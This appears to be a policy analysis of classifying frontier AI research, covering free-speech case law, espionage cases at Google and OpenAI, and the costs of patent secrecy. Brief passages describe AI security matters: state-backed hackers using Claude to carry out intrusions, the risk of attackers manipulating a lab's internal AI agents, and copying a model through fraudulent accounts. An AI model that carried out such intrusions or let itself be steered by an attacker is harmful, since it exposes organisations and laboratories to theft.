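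While the case was on appeal, another newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, as Mark and Scher recount. The Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of little more than the word "dismissed" and the date, October 1. The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story.

No higher court has since decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, or whether the government could have punished the magazine after publication. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification. Later judges may find the opinion persuasive, but a trial judge's temporary order does not bind them.

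### The Pentagon Papers test

Mark and Scher expect that enforcing a classification law for AI research would involve a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids private people to publish something. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think academic research has the strongest protection and commercial research probably has some too. The government could mark a paper secret without violating the First Amendment, but it would face the presumption if it asked a court to stop publication.

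The government can block publication on national security grounds only in narrow circumstances. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that the government could stop people from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. The leading modern case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of American decisions on Vietnam.

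Mark and Scher read that case as the Court ruling that the government can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." But those words come from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart, which only Justice White joined, as a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) makes clear. Justice Brennan wanted an even stricter test, under which publication would have to cause something like an attack on a troop ship already at sea. The Court as a whole held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Stewart's test is the best available guide to what judges would ask, but a future majority could loosen it.

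A method that halves the cost of training a frontier model would probably fail the test. Publishing it would not hurt anyone directly, because a rival would have to read it, train a model with it and then use the model to do harm, and each step is uncertain. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, also point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear bombs can do, while AI had shown no comparable destructive power. The government would have a better case for suppressing a practical way to break common encryption, because attackers could use it immediately. The weaknesses that AI companies reportedly found in 2026 might also meet the test, depending on how easy they are to exploit.

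The *Progressive* ruling would be the government's best precedent. Judge Warren said the article met Stewart's test, although publishing it would at most have sped up a foreign weapons programme. If higher courts agreed, officials could argue that publishing an AI method does immediate harm by helping China avoid failed experiments. But Warren stressed that the case involved the most destructive weapon in history. He also thought the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case was that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing the information. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but the government would still need evidence of comparable danger.

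The law's wording would also matter. Warren found that the Atomic Energy Act was not too vague or broad when applied to a description of a hydrogen bomb. A law covering "all data concerning" the training of large models would be much harder to defend, because it would cover even ordinary teaching.

Officials could instead wait for publication and prosecute the author. Courts treat punishment after publication separately from prior restraint, and may accept weaker proof of harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use this case to defend licences for releasing AI models. The ruling might also support punishing someone who taught a foreign army a particular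 dangerous method, but it gives less support for punishing an author who publishes to the general public. Prosecutors often avoid trials over secrets because the evidence can reveal more secrets.

### Weights, methods and the Bernstein case

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in a form that other people can read and discuss, but people don't read the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. The weights mainly control what a machine does, so courts might apply a less demanding test to a rule restricting them, or no free-speech test at all.

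Their main authority for this is Daniel Bernstein's case against the export controls on encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he developed an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. The Commerce Department was running the controls by May 1999, when judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, ruled for him two to one.

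The two judges in the majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They objected to the licensing rules because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules also set no deadline for deciding applications that reached the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges added that stopping the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment." A two-page description of an AI training method would be much closer to a scientific idea than to a product.

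Mark and Scher make two mistakes about this case. They compare model weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer can run directly, and write that the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code is speech. The judges wrote that they "express no opinion" on object code, since Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher also write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. The Ninth Circuit itself withdrew the opinion on September 30, 1999, when it ordered a larger group of its judges to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger group never decided the case. The opinion is therefore not binding even in California, and it does not settle how the law treats weights.

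Other cases better support Mark and Scher's view of weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Mark and Scher also cite rulings that upheld limits on software for making untraceable guns. These rulings suggest that the government could restrict weights because of what a model can do, without objecting to any idea the weights might express.

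The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* argued that encryption source code is mostly a tool and that very few people want to read it. That argument is more convincing for model weights than for source code. A challenger could still present evidence that researchers share weights to study them, and judges might then ask whether the rule allowed such sharing.

### Why Congress would have to act

The President probably could not create a born-secret rule for AI without Congress. Mark and Scher rely on the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings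 of unclear laws. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so a general rule on AI research would almost certainly count as a major question.

Of the existing laws, a President would probably be most tempted to use the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for part of his 2023 order on AI. But Congress meant that law to secure supplies for national defence, and a ban on publishing research would not do that. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before President Trump revoked it, so this use of the law remains untested.

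Congress would also have to decide how quickly officials could change the rules. An agency normally sends a major rule to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, takes public comments for one or two months, and then waits up to 90 days for a second review. Getting permission to collect information from companies can take a further 208 days. By then laboratories might have replaced the methods the rule described. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. The exemptions would save time but also remove some limits on officials' discretion, and too much discretion was one of the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*.

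A law could reduce this problem by having officials review particular results instead of making them secret automatically. The Ninth Circuit listed three safeguards that the Supreme Court has required of licensing systems for speech:

- The government may hold up publication only for a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The government must go to court to stop publication and prove its case.

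Congress could, for example, require laboratories to submit any practical attack on widely used encryption and give officials 30 days to seek a court order. The government would still have to prove serious harm, but only for one result that a judge could examine. A born-secret law would lack these safeguards because it would apply before any official made a decision the researcher could challenge.

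### Ways around the constitutional question

The government can avoid much of this by getting researchers to agree to secrecy or by using powers it already has.

The government can pay for research and make secrecy a condition of the contract. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse the money. But in *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge struck down a contract term that let health officials stop researchers from publishing preliminary findings about an artificial heart device. A classified defence contract is easier to defend because the company knows in advance that the work is secret and officials follow formal rules. A company would have a stronger case if officials threatened to cancel its unrelated contracts unless it kept its private research secret.

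Individual researchers can accept secrecy in return for a security clearance, and courts rarely question a decision to refuse or withdraw one. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without showing it to the agency first. He had to give up his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. But Snepp had taken a government job that gave him access to government secrets. If a law required AI researchers to sign such an agreement before they could continue their own private work, they could argue that they had not really consented, and that the government was claiming control over ideas it had never given them.

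The government can issue export-control letters without anyone's consent. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), courts almost never review export decisions, so a company's main hope is to claim that the government has violated its constitutional rights. That claim would be fairly weak against a letter restricting the use of finished models, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but stronger against a letter that stopped a laboratory from explaining a method to its foreign staff. The Ninth Circuit judges thought that even a rule covering only exports burdened Bernstein's right to speak. But a challenge would take time, and the June restrictions ended within weeks.

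An invention secrecy order likewise stops inventors from describing their own work. The Invention Secrecy Act allows an inventor to appeal the order and claim compensation, and the inventor could also sue under the First Amendment. The government would probably answer that the inventor chose to apply for a patent and could be compensated for the loss, and this argument might succeed.

### Which version would survive

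Classified contracts with willing companies, whose staff accept clearances, are the most likely to survive a court challenge, but they do not cover laboratories that refuse to take part. Among compulsory schemes, the legally safest would probably be an act of Congress restricting the weights of models that had shown specific dangerous abilities in tests. A law giving officials a short time to ask a judge to block publication of a few kinds of results, such as attacks on encryption, would be riskier but might survive if the government had good evidence of harm.

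A born-secret law covering all data about training large models would be the least likely to survive a court challenge, because it would restrict universities as well as companies and classify many results that could not do immediate damage. But it would also come closest to putting private research under the same secrecy rules as classified contract work.

The Supreme Court could settle the matter only by ruling on an attempt to stop someone from publishing an AI method discovered without government money or secrets. It would have to decide whether Stewart's test still applies when Congress has passed a specific secrecy law, and whether helping a rival catch up counts as direct and immediate harm. Such a case might never reach the Court, because the government could drop it after a leak, as it did in 1979, and a company that wants defence contracts would have good reason to settle. A university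 researcher with no such contracts would be more likely to pursue the case that far.

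## Whether classification would keep AI secrets from rivals

A secrecy law that survived a court challenge would still do little good if rivals got the secrets anyway. Frontier AI secrets can reach a rival in six main ways, and classification would affect each differently.

| Route | What classification would change |
|---|---|
| Theft by insiders | Fewer people would have access, and thieves would face longer sentences, but a trusted insider could still steal |
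| Hacking | Isolated networks would make it much harder |
| Staff who change employer | They could not lawfully tell a new employer what they know, but they would still know it |
| Copying a model through its answers | Nothing, unless the government also limited who may use the model |
| Publication | It would stop in the United States and continue abroad |
| Independent discovery | Nothing |

The value of a secrecy law depends on how rivals catch up. It would greatly set back a Chinese laboratory that relied on stolen files but have little effect on one that relied on its own experiments.

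### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

The wartime bomb project had many of the protections Aschenbrenner wants for AI, including guarded sites, vetted staff and strict separation between teams, but Soviet spies still got inside. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with a British team. British officials had cleared him, and the Americans relied on their word. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, separately passed information to the Soviets. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of the American one.

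Historians mostly estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A congressional committee in 1951 put the saving at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. On these figures, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to perhaps five to seven.

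One reason Fuchs's spying did not save the Soviet Union more work is that its engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole model weights would need only enough chips to run them, so one theft could save a rival far more of the work than Fuchs did. A stolen training method is more like the stolen bomb drawings, because the thief would still need a large data centre to use it.

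The same security seems to have worked against Germany, since historians know of no German agent who penetrated the project. Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviet Union out of political sympathy, which very few of the project's scientists felt for Hitler. How well vetting works depends a good deal on who the rival is and why people might help it.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft from an American AI company is the one by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, a copy of a Justice Department announcement from February 2025, says that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The charges covered trade secrets about Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands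 of chips into one supercomputer, but not the weights of any model.

Meanwhile, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer with one start-up in China and founded another there, which said in a promotional document that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at work.

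A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). In that ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). But at sentencing on September 1 he called it systematic and brazen, and gave Ding one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the standard sentencing range at zero to six months.

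MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. In October, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities.

The case is good evidence that Google's security was weak. If a disorganised amateur could copy files for a year, a trained spy could probably have done better. The case is much less informative about what China gained. The defence argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

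### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. On October 9 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras had recorded him about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television. The company fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

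Prosecutors have charged the OpenAI engineer only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The October 27 indictment does not accuse him of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. The original complaint also did not establish that the Saudi government was involved, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

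In arguing against bail, prosecutors also said Alfozan had recorded dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September and filed them by date and content, while in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. They alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. His lawyer says Alfozan has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

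In November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, had taken trade secrets or was working for another country, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at the bail hearing on November 24, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge granted a $1 million bond and said there was no "spy story" before him at that point. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20.

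The case isn't yet an example of AI secrets reaching a foreign government. But if the prosecutors are right about the recordings, someone recorded meetings at OpenAI for weeks before the company noticed.

### Would a clearance have stopped either of them?

Classification would probably have kept AI secrets from Ding and Alfozan, but mostly because of their nationality. Ding is a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, and Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and permanent resident, according to NDTV's *No Spy Story*. As non-citizens, neither could normally have got a clearance. The citizenship rule would also have excluded all their foreign colleagues who stole nothing.

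The background check would have helped less. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began stealing three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him, so an investigation at hiring might have found nothing wrong. Cleared staff must keep reporting foreign travel, foreign contacts and outside jobs. Ding hid his Chinese companies from Google and would presumably have hidden them from the government too, but investigators who checked his travel might have caught him sooner.

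Rules about computers and rooms look more useful in both cases. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes application on his company laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which he could not have reached from a classified network. Security staff inspect the equipment inside a SCIF, so hiding a recorder behind the television would have been much harder. But a SCIF protects only the conversations held inside it. Some of the meetings that Alfozan allegedly recorded were about OpenAI's partnerships, which executives would probably still discuss in ordinary rooms.

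Classification does not reliably stop cleared citizens from stealing secrets. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had a clearance and worked on an isolated network when he stole the agency's hacking tools in 2016. WikiLeaks published details of them the next year. The CIA's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also concluded that the agency might never have learned of the theft if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state. An AI laboratory could easily make the same mistakes even after clearing its staff and moving them into secure rooms.

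### Hacking, with and without AI

Classification would probably help most against hackers. The most sensitive government computers have no connection to the internet, so an attacker must get a person or device to carry malicious code in and data out. A large model's weights also take up a lot of storage, which makes them harder to smuggle out than a two-page description of a method.

Isolating a network does not fully protect it, however. In 2008 an infected USB drive brought malicious software onto the Pentagon's classified networks, and the clean-up took more than a year. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached machines with no internet connection at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

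AI could weaken the protection further. Attackers have already used it against ordinary networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few. Defenders of isolated networks have relied on outsiders being unable to steer malicious code once it is inside. Code that included a capable small model might need much less steering, though it would still need a way to get the stolen data out.

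A classified laboratory would also run its own AI agents inside the network, with access to the weights and the training code. An attacker who could manipulate one of those agents would have something close to an insider. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their software before anyone attacks it, so it is unclear which side would benefit more. The government has not published any test of a classified network against a frontier model. But officials evidently don't assume that these networks are safe, since the NSA addressed its December 2026 encryption warning to the people who run sensitive government systems.

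What classification adds to isolation is mostly compulsion and government help, which matter if companies will not pay for the protection themselves.

### Staff who leave and customers who copy

California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one laboratory and immediately join a rival. The new employer can't lawfully use the old one's trade secrets, but this rule is hard to enforce when the secret is a general idea about what works. Under a secrecy law, a researcher who shared the idea without authority would risk prison, even years later. This would deter researchers who stay in the United States, but it would be much less of a threat to someone who moves to China and doesn't plan to come back.

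Much of what a departing researcher knows would also be impossible to mark as secret. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. Nobody has publicly accused him of taking secrets, but experienced researchers have a valuable sense of which ideas are worth trying, and they take it with them to a new employer. Aschenbrenner would restrict people's freedom to leave, which is much more drastic than restricting what they may say.

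Security officials have themselves driven knowledge abroad. In 1950 they withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of being a communist. The government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led missile development.

Rivals can also learn from a model that a company sells. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to imitate them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not establish how much the copying improved the rivals' models.

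Classifying the training method would do nothing about distillation, because the copier never sees the method. The government would have to keep the model away from foreign users, which Anthropic could not do selectively in June 2026. A laboratory could check its customers more carefully, limit how many answers they may collect, or keep its best model for internal use, all without a secrecy law.

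### What withholding papers achieved

Classification would most reliably stop Americans from publishing. The best historical evidence that this can matter is the graphite measurement that Fermi withheld in 1940. Quist considers it probably the most important of the papers that American scientists held back. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, relied on heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Quist says only that the German effort might have gone differently if they had seen the American figures, which is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's claim.

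Even the cautious version may give secrecy too much credit. The historian Mark Walker writes that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled the graphite measurements, and that he told army officials. The officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, and they expected to get heavy water from occupied Norway. If Walker's account is right, the American paper would have confirmed what the army already had reason to believe.

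The voluntary system of 1940 also had gaps. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld a paper on how to make plutonium in a reactor. A few weeks later, *Physical Review* published a Berkeley paper that contained a clue to the same possibility. It described neptunium, an element that forms on the way to plutonium. British scientists were annoyed enough that their embassy protested. This problem would arise constantly under an AI law, because a method one laboratory keeps secret may be easy to guess from two or three papers that nobody thought to restrict.

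A 1939 attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret failed largely because its organisers could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. A secrecy law would stop any American author from holding out as Joliot did, but it would not apply to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has published useful methods American laboratories might have wanted to keep secret.

A drop in publications can reveal that a subject has become secret. Quist records that a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. Rivals would similarly notice if American AI researchers suddenly stopped writing about a promising technique. Secrecy can also slow a country's own research, which shrinks its lead just as theft does. Quist thinks that the secretiveness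 of two officials probably delayed the American bomb project significantly.

### How soon rivals would find the same thing

Classification protects an idea only until someone else discovers it. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, is a good test because it is pure mathematics that fits on a few pages. James Ellis proposed it at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997. But Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced essentially Cocks's method in 1977. Neither result came from a leak, and secrecy had kept the practical method from the rest of the world for about four years.

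AI methods may stay secret for less time, because far more people are looking for them. OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. DeepSeek's engineers may have had help from o1's answers, but they also knew from OpenAI's announcement that training a model to reason at length was worth trying.

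Many discoveries in AI also need little equipment. Scher reports a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Eight such chips cost about $250,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and his colleagues used elsewhere. A university department could afford that, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world. American limits on chip exports would therefore not stop Chinese researchers from rediscovering many methods.

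The study can't cover whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept to themselves, because both models come from companies that described them in public papers. Papers also seldom describe the ideas that failed. A team might need only eight chips to show that the right idea works, but many more to find out which of a hundred ideas is the right one. Information about failures could be among the most valuable secrets a laboratory has, since it would help a rival avoid "blind alleys", which is what worried Judge Warren in the *Progressive* case.

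The other half of the innovations took more computing power, and some may matter more. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A rival with few chips might test such a method on a small model, see little improvement and drop it. Secrecy would help most with results like these, because chip controls make them hard to rediscover. A law that classified every training method would treat them the same as ideas a graduate student could find in a month.

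### The lag of open-weight models

People on both sides cite how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated it at about four to eight months. Both estimates are a year old, and the gap may have changed since.

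Followers could have caught up with American laboratories by stealing methods, training on a closed model's answers, reading published papers or making the discoveries themselves. A short lag is consistent with any of these, so it doesn't by itself show that the laboratories can't keep secrets. Closing one route might not lengthen the lag much if the followers could switch to another.

The lag is also a poor measure of the distance between the United States and China. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Laboratories use new models internally before they release them, so the true lead may be longer than the release dates suggest. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular tests, making it look closer to the frontier than it is. Tests on realistic tasks that developers have not seen, such as breaking into a simulated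 company network, are harder to prepare for, but they still measure only how well a model performs.

### What evidence would settle the question

Historians needed confessions, decoded cables and, decades later, documents from Russian archives to judge how valuable Soviet spying was. Congress would have much less time to decide whether to classify AI research, but it could get better evidence than it has now.

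American laboratories could give a trusted government body a dated list of their important unpublished methods. Analysts would then look for the same methods in Chinese models and papers. If Chinese developers regularly adopted unpublished American methods as quickly as published ones, leaks would be a likely explanation. Speed alone would not prove a leak, because several teams often reach the same idea at once. Shared details with no technical reason, such as an odd setting or a repeated mistake, would be much stronger evidence. Laboratories could plant such details in internal documents and watch for them to appear elsewhere.

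Intelligence agencies may already know part of the answer, and could publish how many thefts they have confirmed and how each one happened without naming their sources. Outsiders could then check the claim by Harris and Harris that China has penetrated every leading laboratory. To measure how much distillation helps rivals, a company could cut off suspected copiers and see whether their next models improved more slowly. The NSA could test a laboratory's isolated network by attacking it with the best available models and report the results to Congress in secret.

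Which law would help most depends on how rivals acquire their knowledge. If they mostly steal files or copy models' answers, better security and stricter control of customers would do nearly as much as classification. If they mostly make their own discoveries, even the large advantage that Aschenbrenner attributes to algorithmic secrets would fade within a few years, whatever Congress did. A born-secret law would add much only if rivals relied on information that Americans now lawfully share in papers and conversation, and that rivals could not soon work out themselves.

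## What classification and clearances would cost in research speed and staff

Aschenbrenner used 10% to illustrate how much proper security might slow AI research, but nobody has measured the actual slowdown. Economists have been able to measure a similar effect for patents because the US government has ordered thousands of inventors to keep their inventions secret and later let most of them publish.

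### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the secrecy orders that the Patent Office issued under a law of July 1940. Officials imposed them on roughly one in 25 patent applications, hiding about 11,200 inventions in fields from radar and cryptography to synthetic rubber. They lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945.

Officials tended to hide the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the mass release, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared how often later patents cited secret and open patents from the same year and technical field, and checked whether the gap in citations changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He treated a citation as a sign that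 others had built on the invention or done closely related work.

After this adjustment, among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Gross found no detectable effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The difference came mainly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-on work without permanently stopping others from building on the inventions.

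Firms also became less likely to patent after the war in fields where officials had kept a large share of their wartime patent applications secret, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts. Gross thinks this pattern points to less research, because he would expect large firms to switch to trade secrets more readily than small ones. Some of the affected firms may still have made that switch.

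Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 he found no significant difference between the two groups.

The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents spread through other patents and books only from 1945 onwards. This does not show whether the orders prevented spying, since anything Soviet agents copied would not have appeared in American books. Gross could not establish how much the orders reduced American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

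### Secrecy orders after 1951

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, looked at peacetime orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, for patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they went back a step and studied the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched 505 of these with 1,244 others that had the same technical field, filing year and number of citations up to the date of the order. The only known difference was that the next invention in the line had disappeared from view for at least three years.

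During the secrecy period, the older patents each received about 1.35 fewer citations than their matched patents, a shortfall equal to 41% of the average for the whole sample. Extending the count to five years after publication raised the shortfall to 45%, so the lost work did not simply arrive late. A different statistical model gave smaller losses, of 29% and 33%. Orders lasting less than a year had no significant effect, as expected, because the Patent Office then took more than a year to publish any patent.

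De Rassenfosse and colleagues think that invention itself declined, rather than that inventors continued the same research without patenting it. They point out that citations also fell among firms without defence contracts, which had less reason to know what officials considered sensitive. They warn that their results may not apply to companies that choose secrecy for themselves.

The orders could also outlast their purpose. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, a Michigan company. Because the tiles were classified, even the scrap needed special disposal, and the Air Force faced a bill of around $650,000. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. Conductron had told the Air Force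 that the material had commercial uses.

Inventors rarely recovered such losses. The committee heard of only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested. It called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

### From patents to AI

The 41% figure compares secrecy with publication, but frontier laboratories already keep many of their methods secret. If the government classified a training method that OpenAI would never have published, outsiders would lose little. They would lose much more if the government classified a university's paper or stopped a company from releasing an open-weight model.

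A born-secret law would also cover a whole subject, while a secrecy order covers only one invention. de Rassenfosse and colleagues found no significant loss among inventors within 500 kilometres, perhaps because people in the same region already share much of their knowledge. Most American frontier laboratories are around San Francisco, where researchers often talk to each other and change jobs. A law that made those conversations a crime could do damage that the patent studies would not have detected.

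Delays also matter more in AI. The secrecy orders in the later study lasted about four years on average, and a training method may be obsolete long before then. Officials who were slow to declassify it would hold back researchers without protecting much.

Gross's result for contractors is more encouraging for Aschenbrenner's plan to have the laboratories work with the Pentagon on a joint project, because researchers inside the project could still build on one another's results. Start-ups and universities outside it would be in the same position as the small firms that gave up on a field.

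### Nuclear power and KMS Fusion

Congress decided in 1954 that nuclear secrecy was too restrictive. Under the 1946 Act, only the government could own reactors, and few company engineers could see the data needed to design them. The 1954 Act let companies own reactors under licence and let officials release more information, and the "L" clearance and access permits followed. American scientists published a great deal about reactors at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. The first full-scale US nuclear power station started up in December 1957.

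We cannot tell how much of this came from less secrecy, because Congress ended the government's monopoly at the same time. The nuclear industry hardly existed while the strict rules applied, but AI companies already have customers, so the same rules would disrupt them immediately.

KMS Fusion, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to do private research in a field that remained partly secret. According to Scienceline, the physicist Keith Brueckner came back from a 1968 Soviet fusion conference with the idea of using lasers to produce fusion energy. The Atomic Energy Commission wasn't interested. Brueckner did theoretical work with Defense Department money, then took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur.

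Laser fusion squeezes a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse, and some of the physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled going to the Commission's headquarters to tell its Director of Classification about the work. The company tried to patent its ideas and got the Commission's approval to continue. A former head of the Energy Department's classification office told the Federation of American Scientists he remembered officials considering some of the company's technology classified. He also called the Wikipedia account of the case "inaccurate in many ways", so the more dramatic versions of the story deserve caution.

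In 1974 KMS produced neutrons from laser fusion, an important early result, but the company later fell apart, having achieved much less than Brueckner had promised, Inverse reports. Secrecy probably was not the main reason, since laser fusion turned out to be far harder than its early supporters expected. Brueckner's patent applications even led the government to declassify some of its own earlier work, which helped open the field. Other parts stayed secret until a decision in December 1993, after which researchers in Japan and Germany got a closer look, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

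The case suggests that a born-secret law would not necessarily end private research. But it would let an agency decide whether a company could continue, and that agency might already have turned the idea down. A start-up would have to explain this risk to its investors.

### How many researchers could get a clearance

A clearance rule would delay citizens and exclude most non-citizens. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take six months to more than a year. These waits may have changed since it was published. The rules on past drug use could also disqualify or deter some applicants, particularly in Silicon Valley.

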